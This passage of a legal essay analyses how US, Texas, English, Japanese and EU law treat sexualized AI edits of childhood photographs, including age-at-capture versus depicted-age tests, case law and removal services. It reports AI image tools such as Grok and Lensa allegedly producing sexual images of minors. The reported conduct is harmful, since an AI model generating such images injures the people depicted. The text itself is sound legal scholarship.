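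The offence in the designer's case may also not cover a private edit, because it requires a purpose of distributing the image to many people or to the public. But the act separately punishes providing child pornography to even one person. A company whose system returned the picture to the 36-year-old might therefore risk an offence that she did not commit.

### Authority over one's own childhood

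Even if the law forbids an edit, a person may have a moral claim to decide about her own past. The 36-year-old can decide whether to restore the 2004 photograph, put it online or burn it. Adults publish their childhood diaries and write about abuse they suffered, and nobody thinks they need permission from their younger selves.

One could argue that she has the same authority over a sexual edit. She has the judgement she lacked at 14, it is her own childhood, and she would bear most of the embarrassment if the picture spread. On this view, refusing her for her own good would treat a grown woman as a child. One could object, as Ueda does, that the picture shows a girl who could not have agreed to appear in it. But the same girl could not have agreed to the publication of her diary in an adult's memoir, so on its own this argument would rule that out too.

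The better reason against the edit is that it could harm others. A copy of the file would look no different from one made by an abuser. Someone who finds it cannot tell that she agreed, and someone who trades in such pictures does not care. She has the authority to accept risks to herself, but not risks to other children. How much weight those risks deserve depends on how likely the picture is to leave her possession.

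For survivors of child sexual abuse whose pictures still circulate, the main benefit of lasting protection is that nobody can claim the pictures became lawful when the survivor turned 18. The trial court made this point in the designer's case. A survivor may have reason to keep a copy herself, for example as evidence. The Japanese possession offence applies to people who keep such material for sexual gratification, so it would not cover her. This is another reason to separate a survivor's control over her own history from permission to create or spread new sexual pictures.

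### Why a service may still refuse

A company may refuse an edit that would be lawful and morally acceptable. The 36-year-old's authority over her photograph gives her a claim against people who use it without asking, but it does not oblige anyone to make a sexual picture for her.

The company also knows much less than she does. A stranger could have sent Lensa the same childhood portraits that Snow uploaded of herself. Even if the service checked her identity and matched her adult face to the child's, it would not know whether a partner was pressuring her. Offences that depend on consent, such as the UK offence of creating intimate images of adults, raise this problem too, but a mistake about a childhood photograph is worse. Wrongly refusing her request denies her one picture, whereas wrongly accepting a request from someone like Jane Doe 4's stepfather produces sexual images of a child.

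This justifies a firm refusal to sexualize childhood photographs, even when the user claims to be the person in them, but not a refusal to edit childhood photographs in general. An adult who wants to repair a scratched school portrait gives the service no reason to suspect abuse, and banning such requests would protect nobody.

### How grown people can get pictures removed

Which removal service can help also depends on the person's age when the picture was taken. Take It Down, a free service of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, handles naked or sexual pictures of people taken before they turned 18, and adults can use it for pictures from their childhood. It is separate from the TAKE IT DOWN Act. StopNCII, a British service, helps adults with intimate images that show them at 18 or older. A woman of 40 whose abuser photographed her at 12 would therefore use Take It Down.

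An edited picture fits this division less neatly because it wasn't taken with a camera. If the choice of service depends on St. Clair's age in the source photograph, she would go to Take It Down for the altered picture of her at 14 and to StopNCII for the pictures made from her adult photographs. If it depends on her age when the pictures were edited, she would go to StopNCII for all of them, including the one of her at 14.

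Both services create a digital fingerprint of the picture on the user's own device and send it to participating companies, which search for matching files. The picture itself does not have to leave the device. This helps with copies of a known picture but is less useful against a series of AI edits, because each edit can look different enough to need its own fingerprint, and the fingerprint of the source photograph may match none of them. To fingerprint every edit, Jane Doe 4 would need access to every file that her stepfather allegedly had made.

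People in the European Union also have a right to erasure under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 17(1)(f) lets a person demand deletion of data that an online service collected from her as a child on the basis of consent. According to Recital 65, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the article, she keeps this right as an adult because a child may consent without fully understanding the risks and later want the data removed, especially from the internet.

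The article fits a woman who posted her own photograph on a social network at 14 and wants it deleted at 36. It fits the cases in the previous section less well. Jane Doe 4 did not give her photograph to Grok as a child, and the sexual pictures did not exist until her stepfather allegedly used the chatbot. In the EU, someone in her position could rely on another part of Article 17, which requires companies to delete data they have processed unlawfully, whatever the person's age. The right to deletion has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims.

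Under the GDPR, an adult can choose whether to demand the removal of a photograph taken of them as a child. But under Ueda's reading of Japanese criminal law, publishing a sexual picture of someone as a child is an offence even if that person, now grown, wants it online.

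## How does United States law tie age to the source photograph?

Under United States federal law, a recognisable person counts as a minor if somebody made the picture from an image of them under 18, however old they are now. Japan's Supreme Court reached a similar result by interpretation, but Congress wrote it into a definition in 1996. Texas law used to consider only the child's age when "the image of the child was made", but the state adopted a source-photograph rule in 2023. Under both the federal and Texas rules, the picture must also be sexual in a way that the statute defines.

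### What makes someone an "identifiable minor"

The U.S. Code's *§ 2256. Definitions for chapter* treats a sexually explicit picture as child pornography if a real minor took part in the sexual conduct when it was produced. A digital picture also counts if it is indistinguishable from one of a real minor. Paragraph (8)(C), which matters most for old photographs, covers a picture created, adapted or modified so that an "identifiable minor" appears to engage in the conduct. American courts call these "morphed" images.

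An identifiable minor must be recognisable as an actual person by their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. The person must also meet one of two age conditions. The first is that they were "a minor at the time the visual depiction was created, adapted, or modified", which depends on their age when the photograph was edited. The second is that they are someone "whose image as a minor was used" to create, adapt or modify the depiction, which depends on their age when the photograph was taken.

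The table applies both tests to photographs of the person born in March 1990.

| Source photograph | Date of edit | Under 18 at the edit? | Under 18 in the source photograph? | Identifiable minor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | June 2007 | Yes, 17 | Yes, 14 | Yes |
| June 2004 | June 2026 | No, 36 | Yes, 14 | Yes |
| June 2015 | June 2026 | No, 36 | No, 25 | No |

For edited photographs, the federal test depends on the person's age at capture. Age at edit does not change the answer in any row, because anyone who is a minor at the edit was also a minor in the source photograph. Age at edit matters only when somebody makes a recognisable picture of a child without using an image of that child, for example from a written description.

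The definition does not mention how old the person looks in the edited image. In the 2026 edit, the face looks about 25, but the editor used an image of the person as a minor. A defendant could argue that no minor "appears" to be doing anything in a picture of a 25-year-old. That argument seems to fail under the definition, which depends on who the person is and which image the editor used.

The altered-image rule does not require realism either, so a crude collage can qualify if the person is recognisable. The prosecution need not prove who the person is, but it must prove that the source photograph showed someone under 18. That may be difficult if investigators find only an edited image in which the person looks 25, and not the source photograph.

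Models trained on several photographs are harder to classify. If someone trained a model on pictures of a person at 10, 14 and 25, the two pictures of a minor helped shape the model, so a court could reasonably say that its maker "used" them in creating each output. But the main cases on altered images concern faces pasted onto other people's bodies and give little guidance about training.

Both ways of meeting the age condition long predate generative AI and appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Definitions For 18 U.S.C. 2251, 2251A, 2252A And 2252* (2000). Congress has since amended other parts of the section, most recently in 2018, but has not changed the definition of an identifiable minor.

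### The picture must also show sexually explicit conduct

Someone who colourises the 2004 school portrait has adapted a picture of an identifiable minor, but this is not a crime because the offence requires "sexually explicit conduct", real or simulated. The U.S. Code lists sexual intercourse, bestiality, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and "lascivious exhibition" of the anus, genitals or pubic area.

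Many sexualized edits fall near the edge of that list. The picture of St. Clair at 14 in a bikini, if Grok made it as she alleges, would satisfy the age condition. It is much less certain that the picture shows sexually explicit conduct, since a bikini covers the areas listed in the definition. But Congress declared in 1994 that an exhibition can qualify even if the person is clothed and the outline of the body isn't visible through the clothes. A court would therefore have to look at the pose and at what the picture emphasizes.

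The statute has no exception for the person in the picture. On a literal reading, if the 36-year-old made a sexually explicit edit of her own 2004 photograph and kept it, she would possess child pornography. The U.S. Code's *§ 2252A* sets a maximum of 10 years in prison for a first possession offence. The maximum rises to 20 years if the picture involves a minor under 12, though the section does not specify when to measure that age. For an edited picture, it is presumably the person's age when the photograph was taken, since they may be an adult by the time of the edit.

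The federal offence requires knowing possession and a link to interstate or foreign commerce, which transmission over the internet will usually provide. A person has a defence if they had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This could help a user who received one or two explicit pictures without asking for them, but not someone whose avatar app returned three or more.

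### Why a de-aged adult falls under a different rule

An editor could instead start from the 2015 photograph, taken when the person was 25, and make a sexual picture in which she looks 14. She was an adult both when the photograph was taken and when it was edited, so she is not an identifiable minor, and no child took part in producing the picture. The picture can still be child pornography if it is indistinguishable from one of a real minor.

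Under the U.S. Code, a picture is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary person would conclude that it shows an actual minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The outcome therefore depends on the depicted age and on realism. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. This rule also covers a somewhat narrower list of sexual conduct, and an exhibition of the body must be graphic or simulated.

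Two editors could thus produce nearly identical pictures of the same woman as she looked at 14, one from the 2004 photograph and the other from the 2015 photograph, and face different charges. The difference comes from the Supreme Court's decision in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002). The 1996 law had banned any sexually explicit picture that "appears to be" of a minor, according to *Child Pornography Produced Without an Actual Child* (Cohen, 2003), a report for Congress. The court struck down that ban because it covered pictures made without any child, including films with young-looking adult actors.

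In 2003 Congress replaced "appears to be" with the present test and rewrote a defence in section 2252A(c). A defendant can now avoid conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce the picture. The editor of the 2015 photograph could use this defence if he gave notice at least 14 days before trial.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, supported that reading in a case about Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer. The ABA Journal's *Lawyer Acting as Expert Witness Violated Child Porn Law With Court Exhibits* quotes the judges' remark that he could have altered an adult's picture to resemble a minor in a sexual act. The judges cited this defence in writing that federal law does not prohibit such pictures, and added that the First Amendment protects them unless they are obscene. They did not need the remark to decide the case, because they faulted him for pictures made from photographs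 of children.

The defence is less useful to someone who only finds the picture. Before Congress acted, Cohen pointed out that people charged with possession may have no way to prove who appears in a picture. A person who downloaded the de-aged output would need to find the 2015 photograph, or somebody who knew about it, to prove that its subject was 25.

### The defence has its own problem with dates

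Under section 2252A(c), a defendant prosecuted over an altered image of an identifiable minor cannot raise the defence that the image was produced without using an actual minor. Someone who sexualized the 2004 photograph therefore cannot avoid liability by proving that software generated the body.

The same section contains another defence, which applies when a picture was produced using actual people engaging in sexually explicit conduct and each of them was an adult "at the time the material was produced". The exclusion for altered images does not mention this defence, but it still would not help the person who used AI on a clothed school portrait, because nobody in the portrait was engaging in sexual conduct.

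The defence might help someone who pasted the face from the 2004 photograph onto a picture of an adult actor having sex. Only the actor, an adult, was engaging in the conduct, so the words of the defence seem to fit. But accepting it would remove much of the altered-image rule, because most of the cases involve a child's face pasted onto an adult's body. A court could avoid that result by deciding that the editor had used the child as well as the actor.

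The words "at the time the material was produced" also raise the same question as the old Texas wording. If the source photograph was a sexual picture of a child, as in the Japanese designer's case, an editor could claim that he "produced" his version decades later, when the person was an adult. On that reading, anyone could gain a defence by retouching an old abuse photograph. It would be more sensible for a court to count the person's age when they engaged in the conduct, which is their age at capture.

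Prosecutors can avoid both defences in some cases by charging an offence that Congress added in 2008, which covers distributing an altered image of an identifiable minor or producing one with intent to distribute it. That offence carries up to 15 years, with no minimum. The general offence of distributing child pornography, to which the defences can apply, carries 5 to 20 years for a first conviction. Neither offence covers an edit that someone makes and keeps private, so a prosecutor would have to charge possession.

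### How Texas adopted the source-photograph test

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2700* (2023) added a clause on edited pictures, under which the age that counts is the child's age in the source photograph. Much of the clause's wording follows the federal definition of an identifiable minor. The bill passed with one vote against it across the two chambers and took effect on 1 September 2023.

Texas S.B. 1621, in force since September 2025, repealed the separate clause and moved its wording into a new definition, "depiction of a child". The source-photograph test in that definition is therefore two years older than the act. FindLaw's copy of the statute, current to January 2026, contains the same definition.

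Each act applies only to offences committed after it took effect. An offence counts as earlier if any element occurred before that date. Somebody who edited the 2004 photograph in 2022 and still has the file could argue that the 2022 wording applies, because his possession began then. A prosecutor would presumably reply that he commits the offence again by keeping the file.

### What must the accused know?

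Even for edited pictures, the 2025 act requires that the accused knew, or should have known, that the child was under 18 when "the image of the child was made". Those words presumably refer to the source photograph, because otherwise the source-photograph test would fail for anyone who had turned 18 before the edit.

The act's wording supports that reading. The Texas Legislature distinguished between the "image" of a child that someone uses and the "visual material" that someone creates or modifies from it. In the example, the image is from 2004 and the visual material is from 2026.

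A defendant could answer that a criminal law should state plainly what he had to know. The designer's lawyers made a similar argument in Japan and lost. A Texas court would probably reject it for the same practical reason, but lawmakers could remove the doubt by mentioning the source image in the knowledge requirement.

Even on the better reading, the requirement affects the editor and later recipients differently. The editor had the 2004 photograph and could see that the girl was about 14. A recipient may have only the output, in which she looks 25, and no reason to suspect that it came from a childhood photograph. He would then have a real defence, although the picture itself meets the definition. If she still looks 14 in the output, he will find it much harder to claim ignorance.

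### Texas also counts how old a generated child looks

The 2025 act created a separate offence for a "computer-generated child". The depiction must appear to show someone under 18, come from AI or other software, and be virtually indistinguishable from an actual child to a reasonable person. A sexual picture made by de-ageing the 2015 photograph could qualify, even though the woman was an adult in every image the editor used.

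To prove the mental element, the prosecution can show either that the accused should have known the depiction appeared to be of someone under 18, or that he believed the child was real. The date of the image becomes an issue only if the case depends on that belief.

In Texas, possessing a depiction of a real child is a third-degree felony, rising to second degree for 10 or more depictions and first degree for 50 or more. For a computer-generated child, the charge starts one grade lower, as a state jail felony. A single batch from an image generator can reach the highest threshold, since the smallest that Lensa sold contained 50 portraits. If a picture looks like a real child, the law presumes that it shows one, but the accused can rebut the presumption. Evidence that the source photograph showed an adult could therefore reduce the charge without ending the case.

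Even for real children, the act measures age in two ways. The sentence for possession increases if the child was under 10 when "the image of the child was made". The sentence for promoting the material increases if the child "appears to be" under 10. If an editor made a nine-year-old look 15, the increase might apply to possession but not to promotion.

Texas's rule on generated children may be vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. It resembles the federal rule on indistinguishable pictures, but it has no general defence for someone who proves that no actual minor was involved. It does protect a person no more than two years older than "the depicted child", but a child who does not exist has no actual age to compare. The act also does not require the picture to be obscene. A defendant could argue that it repeats the fault the Supreme Court found in 2002, while Texas could reply that the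 act covers only realistic pictures.

### How courts treated altered pictures of real children

The First Amendment protects most pornography of adults. In New York v. Ferber (1982), the Supreme Court held that it does not protect child pornography, partly because circulating a record of abuse harms the child further. An altered picture may show a real child without recording any abuse, so Ferber does not settle whether the government can ban such a picture.

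The Supreme Court did not settle the question in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition either, because nobody had challenged the altered-image rule in that case. The Court observed that altered pictures "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the material in Ferber than wholly invented pictures are. That remark was not a ruling, but judges in later cases have relied on it.

In *United States of America v. Dale Robert Bach*, the Eighth Circuit upheld Bach's conviction over a picture he had received, in which somebody had put the face of a well-known child entertainer on the body of another nude boy. Judge Murphy (2005) reasoned that the picture harmed the entertainer and also recorded the exploitation of a real child. The case differs from the usual one, in which an innocent photograph is made sexual, because the body was also a child's. Murphy accepted that the altered-image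 rule might violate the First Amendment in other cases. Judge Heaney agreed with the result but thought Bach might well have won if he had challenged the whole rule.

In *US v. Hotaling* (2011), the Second Circuit held that pictures like Hotaling's, which combined the faces of girls with the bodies of adult women, are not protected speech. The court also rejected the claim that the rule was too vague, because the rule gives definite standards for what is illegal.

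Boland had no sexual motive. As an expert witness for people accused of possessing child pornography, he made exhibits from stock photographs of children to show juries how hard it was to tell real pictures from fakes. According to the ABA Journal's *6th Circuit*, in 2012 the appeals court approved an award of $300,000 against him, divided equally between two girls. The court rejected his claims that the First Amendment protected the exhibits and that they had harmed nobody. The altered images were therefore not protected, despite their useful purpose and small audience.

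### Why the appeals courts disagree

The disagreement grew out of United States v. Stevens (2010), in which the Supreme Court refused to exclude videos of animal cruelty from free-speech protection. The Court explained that child pornography was a special case because the market for it was "intrinsically related" to the abuse of children.

The Eighth Circuit applied that explanation to Jeffrey Anderson, who had put his 11-year-old half-sister's face on a picture of two adults having sex and sent it to her on Facebook. In *United States of America v. Jeffrey A. Anderson*, Judge Colloton (2014) reasoned that the picture was not in the category of unprotected speech because nobody had abused a minor to make it. The government could still punish Anderson if doing so passed strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it.

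The court decided that the government had met this standard. The girl's injury came directly from the picture, not from a crime that a viewer might commit later. Anderson argued that the bodies were plainly adult and that he had sent the picture privately. Colloton answered that a child can be harmed no matter how realistic the picture is or how few people first receive it. The court left Anderson's 10-year sentence in place.

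Six years later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, disagreed about whether the First Amendment protects this category of picture. Police had recovered more than 30,000 of Clifford Mecham's files with the faces of his four granddaughters on adult bodies. The girls were 4, 5, 10 and 16 in the photographs he used. In *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr*, Judge Costa (2020) held that such pictures are unprotected because they depict an identifiable child.

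Costa thought that the Supreme Court would not have changed the law on child pornography in one paragraph of a case about animals. Its earlier decisions had also relied on harm to the child's reputation and feelings, which an altered picture can cause without any physical abuse. He added that courts had long upheld convictions for pictures that record no sexual act. In one case, a man had filmed his stepdaughters with a hidden bathroom camera and cropped the pictures to make them sexual.

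The Second and Sixth Circuits had reached the same result, but New Hampshire's highest court had held in 2008 that the First Amendment protects such pictures when their production involves no abuse. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Mecham's appeal. The Fifth Circuit's reading fits the older decisions better, though it requires treating the explanation in Stevens as incomplete. The disagreement has had limited practical effect, since Anderson and Mecham both lost. It matters more for defendants whose pictures cause less obvious harm, because under strict scrutiny the government must justify each restriction.

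Mecham did win his appeal against the sentence. The trial judge had increased it for sadistic material, but the Fifth Circuit held that the picture must show pain at the time it was made. His granddaughters' emotional injury came later. The court added that an increase might apply if a viewer could reasonably think the body was a young child's. Depicted age can therefore affect the sentence even when age at capture decides whether there was an offence.

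### Do these reasons apply once the child has grown up?

None of these rulings depended on a person who had become an adult before the edit. The statutory definition covers such a person, but the courts defended it by citing the well-being of children. Colloton described an interest in protecting minors, which a prosecutor cannot straightforwardly claim for a 36-year-old woman.

There are two ways to extend the reasoning. The Supreme Court has said that pictures of abuse can haunt children "in years to come", so it already counts harm felt in adulthood. It has also compared each new publication to a fresh defamatory statement. A woman whose stepfather circulates a sexual picture of her at 11 can suffer both injuries, however old she is when he makes it.

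Jason (2025) argues on another basis in the Alabama Law Review that states may ban all pornographic material that uses an identifiable minor, because it violates human dignity even if the child never learns of it. This argument could apply more easily to someone who has since grown up, since it does not depend on what the person feels while still a child. But it is a scholar's proposal, and the appeals courts have relied mainly on reputational and emotional harm.

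Those harms are hardest to find if the 36-year-old makes the edit herself and shows it to nobody. She might rely on Stanley v. Georgia (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected the private possession of obscene material at home. The Court later refused to extend that protection to real child pornography. Mecham had not raised the question of whether it covers privately held altered images, and Costa expressly left that undecided.

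*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) also concerned possession. The Seventh Circuit considered charges over sexual pictures of minors that a Wisconsin man had allegedly made with Stable Diffusion. The possession charge came under section 1466A, a separate law on obscene pictures of minors that does not require the child to exist. The charge therefore did not depend on the definition of an identifiable minor or on anyone's age in a source photograph.

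The date an image was made may also matter in civil claims. The two girls in Boland's case sued under section 2255 of the federal criminal code, which is open to people who became victims while they were minors. Someone like Jane Doe 4 may have trouble meeting that condition for pictures her stepfather made after she turned 18. Section 2252A(f) of the same code has no age condition and lets "any person aggrieved" by a child pornography offence sue for damages or a court order.

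## What if the edited picture appears to show a different age?

In England and Wales, the law that applies to a realistic sexual edit depends mainly on how old the person looks in it. If she looks 18 or over, the main question is whether she consented. If she looks younger, the picture can be an indecent image of a child, and her consent is generally no defence. European Union law also covers pictures of people who only appear to be children, but it lets member states exempt pictures of someone who was an adult "at the time of depiction". That phrase is hard to apply to a photograph taken in 2004 and edited in 2026.

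### When does a picture appear to show an adult?

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added section 66E to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another person without their consent, unless the maker reasonably believes they consent. The image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of that person. It must also appear to show them in an intimate state, such as naked or taking part in a sexual act, and appear to be of an adult.

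Under section 66G(7), a picture appears to be of an adult if it gives the impression that the person shown is 18 or over. This is true even if some of her physical characteristics are those of a younger person, as long as the predominant impression is that she is an adult.

The avatars Mishcon de Reya described, with a childlike face on an adult body, would be difficult cases under this test because one court might go by the face and another by the body. Clothing and setting may matter too, since the section refers to the impression the image conveys and does not limit this to the body. For example, the same face could look 19 in an office and 16 in a classroom.

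The offence is headed "Creating purported intimate image of adult", but the person in the picture can be any age as long as she looks like an adult. If somebody sexualized a photograph of a girl who is 15 today and made her look 25, the result could meet the definition. The prosecution would then have to prove that she did not consent, which is a strange requirement for a child. A prosecutor would probably look first for an offence against children.

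The 36-year-old who edits her own 2004 photograph does not commit this offence, because it applies only to pictures of another person. If somebody else makes the picture and she looks 25 in it, the outcome depends on her consent. She can consent to such pictures in general, without approving each one. A court deciding whether the maker reasonably believed she consented considers any steps he took to find out.

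Only a magistrates' court can try the offence, and the maximum prison sentence is currently six months. The prosecution must start within three years of the picture's creation and within six months of the prosecutor having enough evidence. If a man made a picture in June 2026 and his victim discovered it in 2030, it would be too late to charge him under section 66E. A person has a defence if they prove they had a reasonable excuse, which the act does not define. Within two years, the government must review how that defence works.

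### Asking for a picture

Section 66F makes it an offence to request such a picture without the person's consent, even if nobody makes it. The person who receives the request can be anywhere in the world. It is also an offence to ask that a picture include or leave out something in particular, such as something about the person's appearance. A request to make her look older seems to fall under this.

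Section 66F applies only if the request is for a picture that appears to show an adult. A court may have no picture to look at, so it would presumably have to infer the depicted age from the words of the request and any photograph sent with it. If someone sends the 2004 school portrait and asks only for the clothes to be removed, the expected result is a sexual picture of a girl of about 14. Section 66F then seems not to apply, but the request could still amount to encouraging an offence against children.

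Under the section, a request must be directed to a person or made available to people, so it is doubtful whether an instruction typed privately into an image editor counts. A user who types one has probably created the picture himself and committed the main offence. According to St. Clair, users of the social network X posted requests for Grok to undress her. If other users could see those posts, a similar request about an adult in England might fall under both sections.

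### The matching test for children

The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and "pseudo-photographs", which are pictures that appear to be photographs, whether made by computer or otherwise. A court treats an indecent pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it gives that impression. As with section 66G, the predominant impression is enough, so a childlike figure with some adult features can still count.

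Section 65 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* applies almost the same test to other pictures, such as drawings and cartoons. It excludes indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs, which the 1978 act covers. A realistic AI edit therefore normally comes under the 1978 act, and an obvious cartoon under the 2009 act.

The table applies the tests to four realistic sexual edits of the woman born in March 1990, all made by somebody else in June 2026.

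| Source photograph | How old she looks in the output | Section 66E | Impression test in the 1978 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2004, aged 14 | 14 | Does not apply | A child |
| June 2004, aged 14 | 25 | Applies if she did not consent | Not a child |
| June 2015, aged 25 | 14 | Does not apply | A child |
| June 2015, aged 25 | 25 | Applies if she did not consent | Not a child |

In this table, two edits that look alike get the same result, even if one began with a photograph of a girl and the other with a photograph of a woman. U.S. federal law can treat them differently because it has a separate rule for pictures made from an image of a real minor.

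Judging age by the edited picture makes the prosecutor's task easier. In the Japanese designer's case, prosecutors lost on most of the images, largely because they could not prove enough about the source photographs. An English prosecutor with a pseudo-photograph of someone who looks 14 does not need to identify the person or trace the original photograph.

A small difference in appearance can have large legal consequences. The maximum sentence for making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child is ten years in prison, compared with six months under section 66E. An editor who makes the same face look 17 in one picture and 19 in the next could face charges under both laws for a single batch.

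Some pictures may also be hard to prosecute under either impression test. If magistrates cannot tell whether the person looks 17 or 19, they cannot be sure that she appears to be an adult, and a jury shown the same picture might not be sure that she appears to be a child. Each court would then have to acquit unless the prosecutor could prove the case another way.

### Where the two tests do not match

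The tests have parallel wording, but the offences cover different kinds of pictures. Section 66E requires something that looks like a photograph or film, so if an avatar app turned a woman's portrait into an obvious oil painting of her naked, the painting would not be a purported intimate image. A similar painting of a child could be a prohibited image under the 2009 act if it met that act's other conditions.

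Section 66E also protects only real people. The Sexual Offences Act normally treats an image of an imaginary person as an image of a person, but Parliament excluded the new offences from that rule. The 2009 act expressly includes imaginary children. This difference makes sense if the adult offence protects a particular person's choice, which an imaginary woman doesn't have, while the 2009 act is concerned with how pictures of children affect other people.

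The two acts also differ in what they count as sexual. If someone in England made a picture like the alleged bikini image of St. Clair, and she still looked 14 in it, section 66E would not apply, and the question under the 1978 act would be whether the picture was indecent. The pictures she says Grok made of her as an adult would fall under section 66E if they showed her in an intimate state. A complaint about one set of pictures could therefore require two prosecutions under different acts.

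### What the tests leave unsaid about a childhood photograph

Neither impression test mentions the original photograph. This omission makes no difference for most of the edits in the earlier cases, because people who sexualize a picture of a child usually leave her looking like a child. An exception is the edit in the table that makes the 14-year-old look like a woman of 25.

Making a child look like an adult in an edited picture is not automatically lawful, even if the grown woman agrees to it. The 1978 act defines a child as a person under 18, and its impression test extends that definition. The act does not expressly state that a picture of a real child stops being one if she looks older in it. The 2009 act also defines a child by real age, then adds a rule that treats other pictures as pictures of children. A prosecutor could argue that a picture can appear to show an adult for the purposes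 of section 66E and still be a picture of a child.

For photographs, the 1978 act uses the person's real age. A person counts as having been a child "at any material time" if the evidence as a whole shows that she was then under 18. The act also treats a tracing or similar image derived from a photograph as a photograph, even if it does not look like one. The Japanese designer's method resembles such tracing, and a court applying that rule would need to know how old the girl was in the original photograph.

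The defence would answer that Parliament wrote a special test for pseudo-photographs because nobody can photograph an event that never happened. An edited school portrait shows a sexual scene that software invented, so on this view the impression the picture gives should decide whom it shows. I don't think one reading has to apply to every picture, since the strength of each depends on the source.

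The defence's reading is more convincing when the source was an ordinary clothed portrait, because only the face came from the child's photograph and the software generated the rest. The prosecutor's is more convincing when the source was already an indecent photograph of a child, because the picture still records what happened to her even after her face is retouched. The original also remains illegal however a copy is edited.

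Sharing an intimate picture without consent is a separate offence from creating one, and an editor who sends pictures to the woman or her family may be harassing her. If the file reaches the United States, the federal rule on identifiable minors applies however old she looks.

### Restoring an intimate photograph of an adult

An archive might want to restore a 1950s nude portrait of an adult model. The result would look like an intimate photograph of a real person, and the archive may have no way to ask for her consent. Section 66E(4) deals with this by excluding some modifications from the meaning of "creating".

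The exclusion applies if the modified picture appears to show the same person, reveals nothing intimate that the original did not show, and adds nobody else. Removing scratches, correcting faded colours or colourising the portrait would normally qualify. Under section 66E, the archive would not need the model's consent for that work, although publishing the result could raise other legal questions.

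If a tear has removed part of the portrait, generative restoration software fills the hole with a guess. Guessing a background or a hand doesn't affect the exclusion. But if the missing part covered the model's body and the software invents an intimate area, the output shows something that the damaged photograph did not. The exclusion would then no longer apply, and the archive would need her consent, a reasonable belief that she consented, or a reasonable excuse.

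The answer is less certain for blurred photographs. A restoration system sharpens a face or body by adding plausible detail, so the output always contains something that was not visible before. A court should sensibly compare the kind of content each picture shows. If the blurred portrait already showed the model naked, a sharper version would reveal no new intimate part of her.

The exclusion does not depend on age, so an editor could make the model look 40 instead of 30 without "creating" an intimate image. If he made her look 15, section 66E would no longer apply and he could commit an offence under the 1978 act. Section 66E(4) applies only to the adult offence, so it would not protect him, nor does it allow anyone to restore an indecent photograph of a child. English courts treat even copying such a photograph as making one.

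### The offence of supplying the tools

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended the law to cover people who provide the means to make these pictures, as well as people who make them. Since 29 June 2026, section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act has made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a "generator of purported intimate images", with a maximum sentence of three years. A generator can be a program, a service or information in electronic form.

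The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was being supplied for use as a generator. An app advertised as a way to undress people in photographs clearly meets it. A general photo editor that sometimes returns nude pictures is harder to classify. Its advertising, its settings and the company's response to complaints could all be relevant.

A supplier has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make these images without consent. Directors and managers can be personally liable if they agreed to the offence or knowingly allowed it. A hosting company is not liable for a tool that a user stored on its service if the company did not know about the tool and removed it promptly after finding out.

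Section 66I uses section 66E's definition of an intimate image, so it too applies only if the picture appears to show an adult. If an app in England today sexualized both adult and childhood photographs, as Lensa did in Snow's test, only the adult-looking nude pictures would count towards the section 66I offence. The bill that became the 2026 act also contained a separate offence for tools designed to make sexual images of children, so the narrower definition does not leave those tools unregulated.

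A company that blocks only outputs that look like children would have no defence under section 66I, because that offence concerns adults. Asking only about consent would not be enough either, since consent would generally not excuse a picture that looks like a child.

### What does "time of depiction" mean for an edit?

EU law combines real age and depicted age in one definition. The *Directive 2011/93/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) defines a child as anyone under 18. Its definition of child pornography includes material that depicts a child in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct, and depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. Article 2(c)(iii) extends both categories to "any person appearing to be a child", and Article 2(c)(iv) extends them to realistic images of a child.

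The directive requires member states to make certain conduct a crime in their national law, and they may adopt stricter rules. Article 5(7), available on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, lets each state decide not to apply the offences when a person who appears to be a child "was in fact 18 years of age or older at the ...".

This exception is easy to apply to an ordinary photograph or film. If an actor looks 16 in a pornographic film but was 22 when it was shot, a member state may exempt the film. For an edited picture, the "time of depiction" could be the day somebody took the original photograph or the day somebody made the edit.

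| Source photograph | How old she looks in the 2026 edit | Her age if the photograph is the depiction | Her age if the edit is the depiction | May a state use Article 5(7)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 14 | 25 | 36 | Yes |
| June 2004 | 14 | 14 | 36 | Only on the second reading |
| June 2004 | 25 | 14 | 36 | It does not arise, because she looks like an adult |

One argument for using the date of the edit rests on the wording of Article 2(c)(iii), which refers to a "depiction of the sexual organs". No such depiction existed when a school photographer took the 2004 portrait. Software made the depiction in 2026, when the woman was 36. A defendant could also argue that a court should resolve doubts about a criminal law in his favour.

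Using the woman's age at the date of the photograph fits the purpose of the exception better. Article 5(7) lets states exempt pictures that look as if they involve a child but do not. A sexualized edit of the 2004 portrait does involve a child's picture, and the woman looks 14 because she was 14. Article 5 also uses "production" for making the material, which suggests that "depiction" refers to something else. If her age at the date of the edit counted instead, a member state could exempt a sexual edit of a girl's photograph because the editor waited until she turned 18. Japan's courts rejected a similar result, although under a different law.

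Even if the date of the edit counts, Article 5(7) may not resolve the case. It applies only to people appearing to be children under Article 2(c)(iii), and a convincing AI edit might also be a realistic image of a child under Article 2(c)(iv). A court could avoid the overlap by limiting Article 2(c)(iv) to invented children, but an edited portrait combines a real face with an invented body, so it does not clearly belong in either category.

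The directive has no equivalent of the American rule on identifiable minors. If the woman looks 25 in an edit of the 2004 portrait, a prosecutor would have to argue that the picture still depicts a child because she was a child in the original. National law may be clearer about such pictures, and an adult who did not consent may have other remedies.

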